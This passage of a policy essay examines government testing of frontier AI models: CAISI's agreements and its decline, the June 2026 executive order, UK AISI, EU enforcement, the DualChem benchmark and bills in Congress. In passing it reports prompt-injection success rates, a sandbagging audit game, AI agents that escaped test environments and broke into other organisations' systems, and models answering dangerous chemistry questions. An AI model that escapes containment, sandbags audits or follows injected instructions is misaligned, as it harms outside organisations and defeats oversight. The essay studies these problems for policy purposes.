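Others hope that public comparison will push companies to improve. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of the startup Gray Swan, hopes for a "race to the top". In December 2026 the company launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks of safety and related behaviour. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks using instructions hidden in what a model was reading succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time against the best model and 94.3 percent of the time against the worst. With a gap that large, the weaker developers could make real improvements before gaming of the benchmarks becomes much of a concern.

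For known failures, the danger of optimising a score is manageable if an independent organiser uses several tests, keeps some secret and replaces them regularly. That does not help with risks for which nobody can write a test. The nearest substitute is to plant behaviours in a model and see whether auditors find them. This is most informative when the auditors fail, because auditors who find every planted behaviour could still miss one that developed by accident. If they cannot find the planted ones, as in the sandbagging game, a government has little reason to trust a clean audit of a frontier model.

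## Would developers take part, and would the public see the results?

The leading American developers already let the US government test their models under separate private agreements, sometimes before release. By December 2026 the public had seen very little of the results. No government has yet asked the developers to compete in a common test and explain their methods to one another, as DARPA's contractors had to.

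### From voluntary agreements to a secret framework

CAISI made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that it could measure what the models were able to do, including tasks they would normally refuse.

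White House officials soon had CAISI take the announcement down, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials were finishing an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Those agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs.

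The order sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order also creates a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

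In August, Semafor reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish it. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records and in September reached an agreement with the government. The White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

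CAISI lost influence and leaders over the same months. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director has filled in since. By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president began calling AI "super intelligence".

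CAISI's budget is small for the job. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts it at about $15 million for this year, including half of a two-year loan, and says that UK AISI gets almost six times as much. The two accounts imply similar budgets for UK AISI, between $80 million and $90 million.

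### Did CAISI really stop publishing?

The week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while they put the order into effect. But CAISI has published two since then. It finished the first, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on 8 July, and NIST published it on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported request. The second, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July and was updated on 12 August.

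Both concern Chinese models, as did CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the request, or relaxed it in July. The administration had its own reasons to publish such comparisons. When CAISI reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, NIST quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying the evaluation showed "American AI dominates".

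Even these assessments became narrower. The 2025 report on DeepSeek had covered censorship, and the administration's AI plan directed CAISI to study how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, complained in a 13 August letter to Lutnick that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer included such findings (Khanna 2026). He also asked why CAISI had been blocked from publishing.

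CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments but still publishes other work, despite a November Associated Press report that it had stopped publishing its research. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which recommends ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents might get out of control. A draft guide followed on 24 November. On 5 December, NIST's news list contained no assessment newer than the one of Kimi K3.

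The public therefore learns about American frontier models mainly when CAISI uses them as a yardstick for Chinese ones. In the Kimi K3 assessment, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Companies with badly defended networks can use this information, because anyone can download Kimi K3 and no developer can withdraw it. The text of the assessment gives the American result only as a group average.

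### What has changed since the speech tests?

The table compares CAISI's testing in late 2026 with DARPA's speech tests of the early 1990s.

| | DARPA's speech tests | CAISI's tests of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task? | A committee made up mostly of researchers from competing laboratories | CAISI, sometimes with a contractor; the NSA and other agencies for classified cyber tests |
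| Who takes part? | Laboratories under contract and volunteers, some of them foreign | American developers with agreements, and Chinese models that anyone can download |
| Who sees the test data? | Everyone, a few months after the round | Only the government and its contractors, unless the test is public |
| Who sees the scores? | Everyone | The government and, at its discretion, the developer; the public in a few cases |
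| Do competitors explain their methods to each other? | Yes, at a workshop after each round | NIST has announced no such workshop |

BBN wrote the test for the first speech task, but companies no longer write the test, which is an advantage. However, competitors used to find the organiser's mistakes. If a classified test contains a faulty question, the people best able to notice the fault may never see the question.

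Losing the workshop matters more for progress. A developer that receives its own result privately learns what its model can do, but not that a rival has a better safeguard or how the rival built it.

The closest thing to a workshop that NIST has planned is a discussion group on AI accidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a group within NIST's AI consortium where organisations that build or evaluate powerful agents would discuss how to monitor and contain them. Companies may find this easier to discuss than how they train models, because several have had similar incidents and a serious one at any company could bring new rules for all of them. But without a common test, nobody could tell which monitoring or containment method worked best.

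### How Britain and the European Union do it

UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation, because it has no power to regulate them. It publishes much more than CAISI, including results that embarrass developers. In its 2026 reports on cheating and on agents' attacks against outsiders, it named the models involved. It also admitted its own mistakes in the report on attacks.

UK AISI does not seem to have lost access because of this openness. Later in the year it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network. Developers also publish some of its findings. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. But companies decide what goes into their own reports, so these lists may be incomplete, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies left out.

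UK AISI's budget and position in government probably explain part of the difference. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In Washington, CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department restricted access to the model in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

The European Commission has had the legal power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

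The Commission is about to test how far these powers reach. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that it plans to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers what a company does before it releases a model. If they are right, the Commission could demand access to models on sale but not to unreleased ones, which worry people most.

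The law can force a developer to submit a model for testing, but that does not make the results public. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and a company that may be fined after an investigation has good reason to say as little as possible. Such inspections are useful for enforcing rules, but they are a poor setting for engineers to explain what went wrong.

Governments already compare methods among themselves. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, the international network of testing bodies, which includes the EU, the UK and the US, published a list of agreed practices and open questions. This gives the testers, but not the developers, something like the old workshops.

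### Why would a company volunteer?

CAISI can offer developers expertise that they would struggle to hire. Government specialists have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. If a company learns before release that its model helps people build a weapon, it can fix the problem quietly.

Some companies also prefer CAISI to the alternatives. OpenAI asked the administration to preserve CAISI's role and publicly called for it to have more money and responsibilities. This support partly reflects confidence in CAISI's staff. It may also reflect a worry that security agencies would otherwise do the testing, since they are more likely to consider a model too risky to release.

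Taking part is voluntary, but developers may feel pressure to agree. According to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, Anthropic had to block foreign users from its two strongest models in June, on orders from the Commerce Department, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that has seen this will hesitate to refuse a request for early access. Even without threats, taking part may become an industry norm, according to the law firm Taft's advice to clients, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

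At the White House in September 2026, the companies also agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether their systems behave as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies do so.

None of these motives would make a company want its scores published next to its rivals'. Face recognition vendors accept this to win customers, and the nearest equivalent incentive for frontier models is government purchasing. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems before the agencies adopt them. If good results in a common test helped win federal contracts, developers would have a commercial reason to enter, and the losers would have a reason to ask what the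 winner had done.

An organiser can also include some models without the developer's agreement. CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2, because anyone can download it. But the organiser can then learn how the model was built only from what the developer has published.

### Trade secrets and competition law

Laboratories in NIST's speech tests submitted transcripts, from which rivals could learn almost nothing about their recognisers. A frontier model's output is more useful to rivals because they can train their own models on it, a technique called distillation. The leading companies forbid customers to use their models in this way. A few hundred short answers would be of little use to a rival, but thousands of records of an agent working through difficult tasks might be very useful. An organiser could reduce the risk by sharing only final answers, or by keeping the full records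 on its own computers and letting each team study only its own failures.

Getting developers to disclose their methods would be harder. DARPA could insist on disclosure because it was paying, but a prize of a few million dollars would not persuade a frontier developer to explain how it trains its best model.

Safeguards are a more promising subject, because a company loses less if a rival's model also becomes harder to misuse, and an accident at one company can damage them all. A detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it, so some sessions would have to be closed to the public. But a closed meeting of twenty engineers from rival companies would still spread a good idea much further than five separate reports to five companies.

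Competition law is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. American law forbids competitors to agree on prices or to restrict supply together, and comparing results on a government test does neither. Legal risk would arise if, for example, the companies then agreed not to release any model that scored above a certain level on a test for dangerous abilities. A court might regard that as an agreement to withhold products, even though it could be excellent for safety.

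A government agency can reduce the risk under competition law by running the meetings, keeping prices and release dates off the agenda, and deciding for itself what follows from a bad score. The US National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 also protects joint research that companies report to the authorities. Courts must weigh the benefits of such research against its harms, and a successful plaintiff gets only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Whether a shared safety test would qualify depends on how the organiser sets it up. The executive order of June 2026 protects the secrets a developer gives to the government, but it does not exempt what developers give each other from competition law.

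### DualChem, a test built by a contractor

The unit cannot write every test it needs on $10 million a year. In February 2025 it signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses. The first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin.

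DualChem has 600 questions, which experts selected and reviewers with doctorates checked. The questions are ambiguous because the same process can make a useful substance or a dangerous one, whereas earlier tests mostly used obviously harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67 percent correctly.

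The models did worse at deciding when to refuse than at chemistry. Scale's researchers found that the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Even when a model identified a question as having a dangerous use, it usually answered.

Scale describes DualChem as a way to study uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone beyond what they already know. The direct way to measure uplift is to give one group of novices the model, leave another group without it, and compare how they do. DualChem scores the models' answers, so it can show whether a model gives correct information but not how much a novice could do with it. CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), came out about a month after DualChem and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

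The arrangement gave CAISI a hard test in a field where it wanted one, and Scale kept the questions secret so that developers could not train on them. Max Fenkell, who handles Scale's relations with government, says the company could do the same in any field the government cares about.

But Scale also works for the industry it is testing. It has long sold training data to AI developers, and in 2025 Meta, which builds its own large models, bought 49 percent of the company. Scale might hesitate to publish a result that annoys a customer. Knowledge of the secret questions could also spread to Scale employees who are preparing training data for a client. Nothing suggests that either has happened with DualChem, but outsiders would have trouble finding out, because Scale wrote the questions, ran the models and published the results.

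Fenkell says the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions, but that is not quite enough, because the choice of questions can determine the results before anyone analyses them. CAISI could add its own questions that Scale never sees, and have a different organisation run the final test. If the models ranked differently on the two sets of questions, CAISI would know to look for a problem. It could also require contractors to list the developers they work for.

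This will matter more as governments buy more of the tests they use. In March 2026 ExecutiveGov reported that the US defence department and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies were asking companies to develop a testing system and methods for writing benchmarks at every level of secrecy up to top secret. The government would set the criteria, and the benchmarks would have to be hard to game. If a benchmark is top secret, the officials who bought it may be the only people able to notice if its author favoured a client.

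### The case for public measurement

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made an early case for government testing in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary lawmaking, so governments should pay for permanent systems to measure what AI can do and how people use it. Officials could then spot dangerous abilities early and rely less on companies for information. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he was not neutral, though letting governments check companies' claims would not obviously favour his own company.

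The American experience supports half of their argument. Measurement gives a government the chance to act on evidence but cannot make it do so. CAISI measured models before release and had some of the best technical staff in Washington, but the administration's decision about what to do about Mythos came out of a struggle among senior officials and advisers.

South Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that advises on digital policy, goes further. In a February 2026 report, described by ZDNet Korea, it calls benchmarks a form of national infrastructure that the state should run. Good test data are expensive to build and maintain, and a company that builds them may bias them in its own favour. Small firms that cannot afford to prove their quality then lose out to large ones. The NIA also wants tests that reflect Korean law and culture, since many Korean benchmarks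 are translations of foreign ones.

The same argument about cost led DARPA to fund the Linguistic Data Consortium, and it has held up well. The claim that the state is neutral is weaker, as Motif's dispute over the criteria in South Korea's own contest showed. For people to trust a public test, everybody must know the rules in advance, and government ownership alone is not enough.

In the United States, the doubts are about political control. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money and attention.

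CAISI's official duties also conflict. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists evaluating American and foreign systems alongside guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A foreign developer would have reason to distrust an evaluator with those duties, even if every score was correct.

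NIST has also left a report unpublished before. In October 2024 researchers at a security conference spent two days attacking AI systems for its ARIA programme and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration but did not publish it after the change of government, according to MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025).

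### The case for secrecy

Semafor's columnist mildly defends the undisclosed framework, arguing that the White House has no real safety standard to hide because nobody can yet certify that a model is safe. In the columnist's view, the government gets a head start in understanding new abilities, especially in cyberattack and defence, and would want to keep that private anyway.

There are also more specific reasons for secrecy. If the NSA published the exact threshold for a covered model, a developer could keep its model's score just below it. A published list of what a model can break into would help attackers choose which model to use. Companies will probably also share more information, and share it earlier, if they trust that it will stay confidential.

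These are good reasons for hiding test questions, exact thresholds and some results for a while, but not for hiding the whole procedure. NIST keeps its face photographs secret and still publishes how it tests, what it measures and how each product performs. The critics' comparison with medicines and cars is fair here, because people can find out how regulators test a car without learning how to sabotage one. UK AISI's publications are the best evidence that this approach can work for frontier models, since they cover some of the same dangerous skills as the American tests.

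If governments don't publish test results, the public has to rely on what developers publish. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had one by the day of release. The companies may have run tests they kept private, and many releases were probably minor versions, but a buyer comparing these models would still find very few published safety results.

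### Delay and regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, has warned that overzealous testing, whoever does it, could slow the release of models. A month is a long time in a market where the leading model can change several times a year. The 30 days in the executive order also end when the trusted partners get the model, so their early access could delay the public release further. But much of the testing can take place while the company finishes its own checks. Regular rounds on dates known in advance, as in DARPA's programmes, would also be easier to plan for than a request just before a launch.

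Sacks also suspects the largest companies of using safety to keep competitors out. In July, during an argument over restricting Chinese models, he called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" trying to eliminate open-source competition. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he had described a mandatory testing plan from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

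The worry is reasonable, because large companies can bear a fixed cost of testing more easily. How serious it is depends on who pays and who is covered. Small developers would suffer most if every developer had to hire an approved auditor. But if the government paid for a common test, as it did in speech recognition, a small company could use it to prove that its model was as good as a famous one, which is what the NIA hopes for. The White House's framework would reportedly apply only to the most capable American models, not to cheaper ones.

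### What the bills in Congress would require

The modest proposals concern CAISI. Its present duties have no basis in law, so an administration can reduce them or abolish the unit. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write those duties into law, raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have authorised $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI has, and put CAISI in charge of licensing private auditors. Transformer reported in July that the draft had little chance of passing in the current Congress.

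By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer described that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
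- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft for discussion with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm outsiders. It would also let the government require limits on how fast abilities grow.

None of the three bills is law. Any of them would largely settle whether developers take part, since a company could no longer decline. They might also make developers more guarded. In the speech tests a bad score could cost a team some funding, whereas under these bills it could keep a product off the market or serve as evidence in a lawsuit. Few engineers would describe their model's failures to a room of competitors under those conditions. Congress could deal with this by separating the compulsory test that decides whether a model may be released from a shared task on safeguards, whose results the regulator could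 not use against participants.

The compulsory test would take time to arrive, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. A shared task on safeguards would need no new law, and NIST could hold the first round without developers' permission by using models that anyone can download. Each team would try to make the same model harder to misuse, so the teams could explain their methods without revealing how any company trains its own models.
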